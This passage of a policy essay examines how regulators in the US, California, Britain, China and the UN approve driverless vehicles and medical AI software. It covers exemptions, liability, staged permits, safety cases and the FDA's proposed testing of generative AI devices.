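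Individually, most of these changes look harmless. A gear display, for example, has no safety benefit in a car that nobody can drive. The change to the brake pedal is a little more complicated. In a Bloomberg interview republished by Claims Journal, Morrison complained that emergency crews are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off" when a driverless car blocks a scene. Even an extra person could not drive off a car that has no pedals or wheel.

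The larger effect is on exemptions. A company currently needs an exemption from NHTSA to commercially use a car that departs from the standards. The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year, and NHTSA can attach conditions on where and how they operate. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once the standards have changed. The cap and the conditions would then go too. At present, exemptions give the federal government its main chance to set terms before a driverless fleet starts work, even though the standards behind them cover equipment such as pedals, not how software drives.

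Tesla put Cybercabs on the road in Austin without an exemption, and NHTSA opened an investigation, Techdirt reported in September. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of the agency, took this as a sign that NHTSA was "super frustrated with Tesla". Because makers certify their own cars, the question of compliance came up only after the Cybercab was on the road.

NHTSA is also preparing rules on how automated systems drive, which the Office of Management and Budget lists as RIN 2127-AM99. NHTSA expects to identify "behavioral competencies", the things a system must be able to do on the road, and to devise an objective, practicable and repeatable test for each. It also wants measures that predict and track safety outcomes. The plan is at the stage before a formal proposal. NHTSA intended to publish an advance notice in October 2026 asking for comments, but there was no sign of it by early December.

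Morrison wants the standards finished before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. He told Bloomberg that the aim is for a maker to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". That is hard to achieve for driving behaviour. For example, the United Nations rules adopted in June require that automated driving "shall not cause a collision", which is sensible but is not a repeatable test. NHTSA is funding a $5 million research consortium to help, but its three-year run would end in about the middle of 2029. If carmakers then get as long to comply as they may now get for emergency braking, the standards would not bind anyone until the mid-2030s.

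The budget office classes the plan as deregulatory, presumably because one federal method could replace a patchwork of state rules. NHTSA is loosening rules on equipment while preparing rules on behaviour, which is consistent because a standard for driverless cars ought to be about driving. The problem is that it has written the proposals that remove requirements but has barely begun on the ones that add them. In June it also withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary programme for federal review of automated vehicles that it had proposed in January 2025. Companies had suggested that few of them would join, and safety groups had objected that it was voluntary. For some years, then, federal oversight of how these cars drive will consist mostly of defect investigations, backed by lawsuits.

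### The SELF DRIVE Act

Congress could close the gap by passing the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390), which would direct NHTSA to write safety regulations for automated vehicles and would let developers remove manual controls. It would also limit what states and cities can regulate. Its sponsor, Ohio Republican Bob Latta, says it would fill in missing national safety rules.

A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat and co-sponsor, withdrew her name and voted against the draft, though she still expected the parties to agree on a law eventually. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that the dispute was about the limits on states and whether companies would have to supply enough data.

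That vote was still the bill's latest recorded action in June, according to wtfvote.us's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), and there is no sign of a later one. In May the full committee sent a separate vehicle safety bill to the House, but Holland & Knight (2026) notes that it contained no major provisions on automated vehicles. Another committee put rules for automated trucks into a large highway bill. Ogozalek (2026) reported in *Graves* that the committee's chairman then said the bill would not reach the floor until after the August recess. If Congress does not pass the SELF DRIVE Act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

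Depending on its wording, a federal law could take away state powers years before NHTSA has any driving standard to replace them. California's DMV, for example, used its power over state permits to bar Waymo from freeways in November. Someone who favours early release could reasonably support national rules and still want the states to keep their powers until those rules exist.

### Health software that needs no review

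The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved in the same direction in January 2026 with new guidance on two kinds of product, though the terms for both are narrower than the headlines suggested.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026) covers programs that advise doctors and other professionals. Congress removed some of these from the FDA's control in 2016. To be exempt, a program must work from medical information such as a patient's records and must not analyse scans or signals such as heart traces. It must also advise a professional, who must be able to check the basis for the advice without relying mainly on the program. In 2022 the FDA read the law strictly, treating a program that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options as a medical device. It now says it will not enforce the device rules against such a program if only one recommendation is clinically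 appropriate and the other conditions hold. An example might be software that reads a patient's record and names the one antibiotic that allergies and guidelines leave open. Software that analyses X-rays is still a device, and software for emergencies generally is too, because a doctor has no time to check the reasoning.

The other document, *General Wellness: Policy for Low Risk Devices* (FDA, 2026), lets companies sell some watches and rings that estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose without FDA review. The sensor must not pierce the skin, and the maker may offer the figures only for general wellbeing. The maker may not claim that the device diagnoses or manages a disease, and the device may not prompt the user to take a specific medical step. The maker must have validated any figures that look like the ones clinicians use. As recently as July 2025, the FDA had warned Whoop,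 which makes fitness bands, that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device.

These terms depend on what the maker intends and claims, but people may use a product in dangerous ways that the maker didn't intend. For example, a person with diabetes can buy a wellness watch and use it to adjust insulin, even though that is outside the intended use. The FDA can still act if a product turns out to be unsafe or its maker breaks the terms. It can also change the guidance more easily than Congress can change a law, which makes mistakes easier to reverse.

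Responsibility is less clear here than for cars. Because the FDA has not approved these products, their makers can't cite approval as a defense in lawsuits. But decision-support software is exempt from review only if a professional can check its advice. If a doctor follows bad advice, the maker can argue that the doctor should have caught the mistake.

### When damages make companies careful

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, asked in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) when lawsuits can replace safety rules. He thought lawsuits work well where companies know more about the risks than the government does, but badly where a company can't pay for the harm it causes or where victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

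A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a repair costs *F* and would prevent *N* deaths, that a court would award *D* for each, and that the maker ends up paying for a share *s* of them. A maker that looks only at money will make the repair when

*F* < *s* × *N* × *D*.

If a repair costs $20 million and would prevent three deaths, each carrying $10 million in damages, a maker that always has to pay faces $30 million in damages and makes the repair. If it has to pay in only half the cases, it expects to lose $15 million and leaves the fault unrepaired. Bad publicity, lost permits and punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish a company, give the maker more reason to make the repair.

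**Insolvency** limits how much a maker can lose. The Japanese company Takata made airbag inflators that could explode and spray metal at the driver. It filed for bankruptcy in 2017 owing more than $10 billion, and carmakers had to pay for much of the largest recall in American history. Alphabet, which owns Waymo, could pay almost any verdict, but a start-up with a few dozen cars could not. California requires companies that test automated vehicles to show that they can cover $5 million in damages, but in 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over one crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system. Regulators could require much more insurance, which would also give insurers a reason to inspect the software.

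**Arbitration clauses** send disputes to a private arbitrator, usually without a public record and often without the right to sue as a group. Tesla's purchase agreement contains one that binds buyers unless they opt out in time. In 2023 a federal judge ordered four of five owners who had sued over the company's claims about Autopilot to arbitrate. In 2024 a New Jersey appeals court decided that a couple badly hurt in an Uber ride had to arbitrate because their daughter had accepted the company's terms while ordering food. Pedestrians and people in other cars have signed nothing and can still go to court, so liability protects them better than it protects customers.

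This bears on Carney's complaint about lawyers. When the Senate considered an automated-vehicle bill in 2018, the trial lawyers' association opposed it partly because it did not ban compulsory arbitration. Lawyers do profit from injury claims, but liability can substitute for approval only if justified claims succeed. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, has for decades run an institute that campaigns for limits on lawsuits. Business groups can't consistently argue that the threat of damages makes approval unnecessary while also asking for that threat to be weakened.

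Proving causation is the hardest problem. In the Florida case, Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have key data from the crash, and an outside specialist later recovered the data from the car's computer. The verdict came six years after the 2019 crash, and by then Tesla had changed its software many times. Many cases never reach a verdict. Around the start of July 2026, Tesla settled another suit over a fatal crash, which involved its Full Self-Driving software, and a settlement usually leaves no public finding of what went wrong. If a medical program is slightly worse for some patients, they may never sue, because they can't tell that the program harmed them.

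Still, lawsuits sometimes expose defects that regulators miss. NHTSA twice decided against investigating airbags that failed to inflate in small General Motors cars. The cause came out because the parents of Brooke Melton, who died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in 2010, sued the company. Their engineer found that General Motors had quietly changed the ignition switch, which in older cars could slip and cut power to the airbags. The company recalled 2.6 million cars in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted 124 death claims. Some of its engineers had known of the faulty switch for about ten years, so the threat of lawsuits had not been enough to make the company act.

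The statistical evidence that liability prevents accidents is thin. Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky, in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), found little evidence that American product liability had made widely sold goods safer. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), studied small aircraft after Congress barred most claims against the makers of planes over 18 years old. Accidents became less likely after that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the maker. That result probably doesn't apply to robotaxis, because the passenger has no controls and only the maker can take more care.

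Liability should therefore work best for a rich company that runs its own fleet, keeps detailed records and injures people who never agreed to its terms. It should work worst for a small company whose health software slightly harms many patients. Lawmakers can narrow this difference. The European Union's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. It also lets a court presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely.

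## The case for staged permission: driverless vehicles

Certifiers ask for evidence that developers can often gather only on public roads, and companies pay damages only after a car has hurt someone. Supporters of staged permission think a regulator can avoid much of both problems by first allowing a few cars on the road under tight limits, then permitting more cars, faster roads and worse weather as the driving record grows. The first mistakes happen in a small fleet, so they hurt fewer people, and the company can fix them before it expands.

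A hypothetical example shows how many injuries limiting the size of the fleet can prevent. Suppose a fault injures someone about once every two million miles, and the company needs a month after the first injury to find and fix the fault. If 100 taxis each drive 4,000 miles in that month, they cover 400,000 miles, and the expected number of further injuries is 0.2. With 5,000 taxis, the total is 20 million miles and the expected number is ten.

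However, the small fleet would take about five months on average to have its first such injury, compared with three days for the large one, so the fault would be found later. If the fault injures someone only once in 200 million miles, a hundred taxis would take about 40 years to have that first injury. Staging can therefore catch common faults with little harm, but rare ones will mostly turn up after the fleet has grown.

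A small first stage is worth having only if what the regulator learns from it can change the next decision. Cutting a fleet to a tenth of its size cuts both its possible harm and its possible benefit to a tenth, so the smaller size alone does not change whether approving is better than refusing.

### California's steps

California's DMV has licensed tests of autonomous vehicles with a human driver since 2014 and without one since 2018. It adopted a thorough revision of its rules on 28 April 2026. According to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, a company now has to drive a minimum distance at each testing stage and prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (Covington, 2026) notes that the revision did not alter the Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for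 robotaxis.

| Step | Who decides | Main conditions | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | Trained test drivers; $5 million of cover for damages | Test on public roads |
| Driverless testing | DMV | 50,000 test miles with a safety driver (500,000 for heavy vehicles); a link to remote staff; a plan for dealing with police and fire crews | Test with nobody at the wheel |
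| Deployment | DMV | The same distance again, driverless; a stated operational design domain | Operate commercially within that domain |
| Passenger service | Commission | The matching DMV permit; for driverless service, a passenger safety plan | Carry the public, free under a pilot permit or for a fare under a deployment permit |

The minimum test distances are modest, since an average American driver covers 50,000 miles in less than four years. Testing over them will screen out systems that fail often, but it provides almost no evidence about the risk of deaths, which are rare even among bad drivers. Regulators therefore have to rely mostly on the safety case.

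The revision also opened the state to driverless trucks. California had banned automated vehicles over 10,001 pounds, and the DMV had been working to lift the ban since 2023, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill against heavy driverless trucks (Insurance Journal, *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs*, 2026). Steve Gordon, the DMV's director, said the new rules "support the growth of the AV industry by enhancing public safety and transparency". Staging appeals to regulators partly because it lets them open part of a market without committing to open the rest.

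Other changes give the DMV more information between permits. Police who see a driverless car break a traffic rule can now send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. Before, they had no driver to ticket. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and local officials can send an electronic order that keeps the cars out of an emergency area, according to Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs*.

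How well staged permission works depends on how regulators decide when a company can advance. In June 2022 the Commission let Cruise, a General Motors company, charge for driverless rides in up to 30 cars. The cars could run only on certain San Francisco streets, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at 30 miles per hour or less, and not in heavy rain or fog. In August 2023 the Commission allowed paid rides across the city at all hours, although it already had repeated complaints from the fire department about cars getting in its way. The small first stage was meant to produce this sort of evidence. That October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits.

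A regulator can also take the steps in reverse, as the DMV did with its freeway ban, which left Waymo's other driverless service running.

### Britain and China

*Automated Vehicles* (Department for Transport, 2026) describes the three layers of control set up by Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Type approval checks the vehicle against technical standards. To be authorised, the vehicle must then pass the "self-driving test", meaning that it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. After that, a regulator monitors safety data and can impose sanctions, while a separate body investigates incidents. The transport secretary must also assess the self-driving fleet's performance every year.

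To be authorised, a driverless vehicle must meet the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The department considers this higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. In June 2026 the department was still consulting on the principles behind the standard and had not yet consulted on the details of authorisation.

A company could in theory pass all these layers of checks and then release thousands of cars at once. Pilots make the exposure gradual. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small taxi-like and bus-like services from spring 2026, ahead of the full system in the second half of 2027. Waymo and the British company Wayve both announced plans for London. A permit for a taxi-like service needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. San Diego's transit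 agency asked for that kind of local say but did not get it. Learning is also a stated purpose of the scheme, since the official who grants the permit must consider whether people will learn from the service how to serve older and disabled passengers better.

China ties its approvals to particular cars and roads. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved the first two models that may drive themselves while a person stays ready to take over. Changan's model may do this in traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 kilometres per hour, and the model from BAIC's brand Arcfox on certain Beijing expressways at up to 80. Both went to designated operators, not private buyers. Beijing's authorities moved the safety operator in robotaxis in steps from the driver's seat to the front passenger seat, then to the back, and then out of the car.

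China is also preparing a mandatory national standard. According to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, China's delegate told a UN working party in January 2026 that the national rules build on the UN draft but add "more detailed provisions". Chinese authorities publish much less about crashes than California does, so outsiders can't easily tell whether each expansion followed from good results.

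### Two UN rules and three dates

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. It issued them as two regulations because countries belong to two different vehicle agreements. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, and UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 one. The two regulations have largely the same technical content but very different legal force.

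The Global Technical Regulation has existed since the June vote, but it binds only governments, and loosely. Carmakers don't have to comply until a country writes the text into its own rules. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start bringing "parts or all" of the regulation into national law, and that a party that decides it can't must give its reasons in writing. The parties include the United States, Canada, China, the EU, Japan and Britain.

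UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) formally notified members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July. The Regulation will be adopted and take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, which points to the end of January 2027. It will then bind every member that has not opted out. The EU, Japan and Britain belong to the 1958 agreement, but the United States, Canada and China do not. Members that apply the Regulation recognise each other's approvals, so a maker can get a system approved in one country and sell it in the others. Each member can still decide whether cars with an approved system may drive without a human. Britain, for example, will also require its own authorisation (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*).

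News reports gave an earlier date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected the rules to enter into force in "roughly one month", and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave this as late July 2026. That date is wrong for both instruments. The mistake may have come from the formal notice, which went out about a month after the vote but only started the six-month period.

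### What a maker has to show

The UN rules require an automated driving system to be free of unreasonable risk and, as a general concept, at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Some systems rely on a person to take over when asked, and if that person doesn't respond, the car must stop safely on its own. Others must drive without anyone ready to take over. Makers of both kinds must satisfy an assessor about the company as well as the car.

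The assessor starts with the company's safety management system, the procedures by which it finds hazards, trains staff, controls suppliers and deals with problems after release. The authority audits these procedures because the company will keep changing the product after approval. A good test result gives little assurance about later versions if nobody at the company is responsible for checking updates.

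Makers must then combine simulation, track tests and driving on public roads. Engineers can simulate a child running into the road ten thousand times, but the simulated child may not move like a real one. Track tests use a real car with real brakes, but the scenarios are few and staged. Public roads have real traffic, but dangerous moments there are rare. A late amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires makers to document what each simulation tool covers and its limits. The authority can run its own confirmatory tests, choosing scenarios that suit the system's operational design domain and the maker's safety claims.

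All this evidence goes into the safety case. After approval, the maker must monitor the cars and report serious incidents and general performance. The January draft required a report if an incident led to medical attention or a tow-away. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American carmakers' trade association, complained that medical attention could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. Each car must also carry a data recorder. Amendments proposed in May would require it to keep images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after.

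None of these requirements ties the number of cars to the evidence so far. A maker can create its own stages by seeking approval for a narrow domain, such as motorways in dry weather, and widening it later. A country that wants the fleet itself to grow in steps has to add a permit system like California's.

### A safety case for one claim

A safety case consists of claims that must be true for the system to be safe, evidence in the form of test results and records, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports each claim. *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) recommends judging the support for each claim from the bottom up before trusting the case as a whole.

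Take the claim that a robotaxi will stop for a pedestrian crossing its path at night, on city streets with a limit of 30 miles per hour, in dry or wet weather. The argument can begin with the stopping distance. At speed *v*, with a delay *t* before the brakes act and a deceleration *a*, the car needs

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *a*).

A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers 13.4 metres per second. If it takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road, it needs about 29 metres to stop (6.7 to react and 22.4 to brake). If it reliably detects pedestrians 40 metres away, it has 11 metres to spare. The claim that the car can stop in time therefore rests on four smaller claims, about its speed, reaction time, braking and detection distance, which engineers can test.

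| Smaller claim | Evidence | What an assessor might ask |
|---|---|---|
| The car notices a pedestrian at 40 metres in the dark | 600 track runs with dummies in dark clothing, some in rain; recordings from night driving | Were there children, wheelchair users, people lying in the road? |
| It starts braking within half a second | Timing logs from the track and from public roads | Does it take longer at a crowded crossing? |
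| It brakes hard enough on a wet road | Brake tests with worn tyres | How does the car know when the road is icy and it should not be driving? |
| It slows down wherever it can't see 40 metres ahead | Simulations of people stepping out from behind parked vans | Do the simulated people behave like real ones? |

The last row fills a gap in the first three. A person may step out from behind a van only 15 metres away, and at 30 miles per hour the car can't stop in time however good its sensors are. At 20 miles per hour it can stop in about 14.5 metres. A careful driver slows down beside parked vans, so the safety case has to show that the car does too.

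The track runs are weaker evidence than they look. If the car notices the dummy in all 600, its maker can be 95% confident only that the car misses fewer than about one in 200 dummies like those on the track, in similar conditions. A taxi fleet passes thousands of pedestrians a night, so the maker needs to record much more night driving or add a second sensor such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light and works in the dark. If it adds lidar, it also has to show that the camera and the lidar don't fail in the same situations.

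Makers get little official help designing such tests. The UN group that writes the rules for automatic emergency braking agreed only in November 2026 that night-time pedestrian tests were a priority, and it expects the new requirements to take effect in September 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The case should also stay open to review after approval. If the cars' records show that the cars detect people at only 25 metres in heavy rain, the first smaller claim is false, and the maker has to improve the sensors, lower the cars' speed or keep them off the road in heavy rain.

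People can also write a bad safety case and believe it. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the case had missed the fatal hazard, partly because its writers assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe and treated the work as paperwork. A robotaxi company with millions of uneventful miles could easily make the same assumption.

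### Few pass marks

The main criticism of the UN rules is that they contain few numerical standards for manufacturers to meet. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting the rules but objected that nobody has defined how well a "competent and careful" driver drives, or how much testing is "sufficient". It also found the rules too detailed in places, since the simulation requirements extend to the qualifications of individual staff. Carmakers have an interest in numerical standards, because meeting them protects a company and the American system of self-certification can't work without them. But people who worry about lax approvals could make the same complaint, because an assessor with no pass mark can approve a weak case.

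The drafters deliberately left the numbers out. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also describes the safety case as replacing a single performance figure. The draft guidance asks makers to explain how they apply the careful-driver standard and does not presume that any one approach is better, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. One maker might compare its cars' performance with crash statistics for human drivers, while another might list what a good driver does and test for each behaviour.

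This is reasonable because a maker can tune a system to pass a fixed list of scenes, much as carmakers once designed airbags around one dummy. The critics also concede that researchers are still working on a measurable human benchmark, so any figure chosen in 2026 would have been partly a guess. In its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, treats the rules as a beginning and not as "the definitive validation of this technology".

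The reply is less convincing on consistency. Two competent authorities could disagree about the same safety case, and under the 1958 agreement a manufacturer needs approval from only one of them. When Switzerland asked in January whether the rules on authorities' expertise also apply to countries that only receive approved cars, Britain's delegate answered that they apply only to the authority granting approval. A country could therefore end up accepting driverless cars based on an assessment that it has no staff to check.

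The guidance is meant to reduce such differences, but the forum will not vote on it before March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). If Regulation No. 185 takes effect at the end of January, the first authorities to receive applications will be working from draft guidance. Britain has meanwhile listed requirements in the Regulation that have no assessment provisions, as well as provisions that don't correspond to any requirement.

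In the United States, the rules may end up being voluntary. The Alliance argues that reviewing a safety case before release amounts to type approval, for which NHTSA has no legal authority. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), NHTSA began collecting comments in July for new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and will continue until July 2027.

The forum plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. One of the smaller questions is whether animals should count as road users, as an organisation called Sentient Futures wants. The experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects. Japan has raised a harder question about "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from reading the camera images to deciding how to drive. The pedestrian case above works by splitting the task into noticing, reacting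 and braking, and testing each part. An end-to-end system may have no separate moment at which the car notices the pedestrian, so the maker would have to find another way to argue that the car will stop.

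## The case for staged permission: medical AI

Medical chatbots, like end-to-end driving systems, are hard to test because nobody can list in advance everything they will have to handle. Patients can ask almost anything, and the software may answer the same question differently each time. In August 2026 the FDA asked whether it should let some of these products go on sale with less evidence than usual if they are monitored more closely afterwards.

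Supporters favour staged permission because real use reveals problems that trials miss. But while a robotaxi company usually starts with a few cars on a few streets, a medical software company could supply hospitals across the country on the day its product is authorised.

### Three routes to market

The United States has three main routes for authorizing medical devices. The 510(k) route relies on similarity to an existing device, while premarket approval requires clinical evidence for the riskiest devices. The third route, De Novo review, is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA reviews the first device of each kind and sets rules for that kind, and later devices of the same kind can use the 510(k) route.

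Stroke software has used both the De Novo and 510(k) routes. In 2018 the company Viz.ai took a program through De Novo review that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist. Competitors could then get similar programs cleared through 510(k) by comparing them with Viz.ai's. This saves a lot of work, but after a series of such comparisons a new product may differ considerably from the one the FDA first examined.

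Most AI devices have come through the 510(k) route, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), which put the total at about 1,450 in June. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 by September. A government spokesperson told the publication that none was a generative AI device, one that produces new text or images.

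The consultancy Innolitics disagrees with the government about one product. Its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes software from the company UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as containing a language model. Innolitics says the software converses with the patient but follows a fixed protocol, so the disagreement may only be about what counts as a generative device. If the government is right, the first generative devices have no close precedent and will probably need De Novo review or premarket approval.

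### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA published the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026. The FDA states that the paper "does not represent draft or final guidance" and does not set expectations for the evidence that device makers must submit. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. After a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, the main guidance took years to arrive.

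The FDA's usual method is to test a representative sample of inputs and outputs. For generative AI devices, the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical", according to a passage quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The FDA therefore suggests matching the evidence to the risk, which it would judge on a two-axis grid.

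The horizontal axis shows how independently the software acts. From left to right, the software only provides information, directs someone to act, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts alone. The vertical axis shows how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

A calculator that estimates a patient's risk of a future heart attack belongs at the left because it gives no instructions. A wrong estimate could lead to years of unnecessary or missed treatment, but a doctor can check it against the patient's blood pressure and cholesterol and usually has time to correct it. The calculator therefore probably belongs in the lower half too.

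A system that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself belongs in the top right corner. Such a system would be useful because brain tissue dies while the patient waits. However, some strokes are caused by bleeding, and in those cases the drug can kill.

More independent software is not always more dangerous. Innolitics reports that the FDA puts advice on adjusting insulin high on the grid, even though the software only gives information, and rates software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat as less risky than the stroke system.

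Makers can't lower a product's rating just by adding a disclaimer. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an instruction may still be an instruction even if the product also tells people to "talk to your doctor." A conversation may also begin with general information and end with a recommendation, so the FDA asks how to judge the whole exchange. It is considering a higher rating for products used by patients, who are less able than doctors to spot a mistake.

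The grid is a sensible way to rank devices, but Covington points out that the FDA has not yet connected it to the three existing device classes or said how much evidence each region would require. A maker can work out that the stroke system needs more evidence than the calculator, but not whether it needs a study of 200 patients or 20,000.

### Ten things to test

The FDA's proposed method resembles the way medicine assesses doctors, who take exams and then practise under supervision. The FDA calls the exam stage benchmarking. The tests would cover the finished product, including its instructions, safeguards and user interface, because a device can be bad even if its underlying model is good.

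Innolitics lists the ten elements, and a maker would choose among them based on the device's use and risk. The questions below are examples of what a test might cover.

| Group | Element | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger | Does it notice an emergency as symptoms develop, without sending everyone to hospital? |
| Safety | Staying within its role | Does it resist manipulation, without refusing reasonable questions? |
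| Safety | Handling uncertainty | Does it sound sure of itself when the evidence is disputed or out of date? |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Does it know current guidelines and which drugs are dangerous together? |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Does it ask follow-up questions before settling on a diagnosis? |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Does it adjust a dose for weight and kidney function? |
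| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Can people with little medical knowledge understand it? |
| Generalisability | Consistency | Does its advice change if the patient rewords the question? |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Does it work as well for people with different accents or dialects? |
| Agentic, for devices that carry out tasks | Planning and acting safely | Does it stop for human approval before an irreversible step? |

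Some of the elements conflict. A chatbot that sends every patient with a headache to the emergency department will never miss a brain haemorrhage, but it will waste patients' money and fill hospital beds, which the FDA would also count as a failure.

Device makers would have to set their methods and pass marks before testing. Graders, whether people or language models, would have to be independent of both the device maker and the company that developed the underlying model. Public test questions are a particular problem because a model may have seen them during training and may score well without being able to handle new cases.

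In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), who advises companies on device regulation, identifies an earlier gap. Device makers normally derive their pass marks from written product requirements, but Lenz notes that the FDA doesn't explain how to write such requirements for software whose outputs vary. An aviation engineer would recognise the difficulty, because the quality of a test depends on the requirement behind it.

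### Five ways to confirm the results

Passing an exam doesn't show how a device will work in a busy clinic. The FDA therefore suggests a second stage, clinical confirmation, and describes five approaches. Take a hypothetical chatbot that advises people with diabetes on their insulin between appointments:

1. In a **retrospective evaluation**, the maker runs the chatbot on information from past patients. This exposes nobody to its advice, but old records may leave out things the chatbot would have asked about.
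2. In a **shadow deployment**, the chatbot works on live cases while its advice stays hidden from the people providing care. This tests it on current patients without affecting them, but can't show whether they would understand or follow the advice.
3. In **standardised patient interactions**, trained actors play patients. They can stage a dangerous situation many times, such as a patient who mentions a dizzy spell only in passing.
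4. In **clinician adjudication**, qualified clinicians judge the chatbot's work on real cases, sometimes without knowing whether a person or the software produced it.
5. In a **prospective study**, researchers enrol new patients and follow what happens to them. Some studies assign patients at random to use the chatbot or receive their usual care.

These approaches run roughly from the least patient exposure to the most, like California's steps from safety drivers to paying passengers. But they are options, and the FDA does not propose that every device go through all five. It says a prospective study might not always be necessary, and asks how makers should choose sample sizes and measures of success.

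The result may depend on what the device is compared with. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA asks whether the standard should sometimes be the care a patient would get without the device, which might be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. Even if the diabetes chatbot is worse than a specialist, it could help someone who can't see one until next month, but not someone who could see one now. An approval based on this lower standard would therefore need to restrict who uses the product, and a regulator may find that restriction hard to enforce once the product is on sale.

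### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The paper's central question is whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring. The FDA describes three kinds of monitoring. The maker could repeat the benchmark tests at set times and after important changes, and could watch for signs that performance is slipping, for example because the patients have changed. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations.

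Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study done before sale measures one version of a product on one group of patients, months before launch, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics is paid to get such products through FDA review, so it has an interest in a cheaper review, but its point about versions is sound.

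How many patients the trade puts at risk depends on how many use the device while reviewers are still looking for faults. Suppose the diabetes chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 conversations and holds 50,000 conversations a month. Independent clinicians read a random 300 of them each month and recognise every mistake. On average, the time until they find the first dangerous answer is

1 / (300 × 0.001) ≈ 3.3 months,

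by which time about 167 conversations have contained dangerous advice. If the chatbot were limited to 1,000 conversations a month at first, the reviewers would take just as long to find the problem, but only about three conversations would have gone wrong.

This is a better tradeoff than staging offers for cars. Faults take longer to find in a small robotaxi fleet because it drives fewer miles. How quickly the chatbot's faults are found depends on how many conversations clinicians read, so limiting its use at first does little to slow learning. Yet none of the FDA's three kinds of monitoring includes such a limit. Without one, the arrangement is closer to early release with better record-keeping than to staged permission.

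The FDA's experience with drugs is also a reason for caution. In 2011 it approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on preliminary evidence and required a further trial. The results, released in 2019, showed no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Makena was an ineffective drug, not a dangerous device, but a device already in use could be just as hard to remove.

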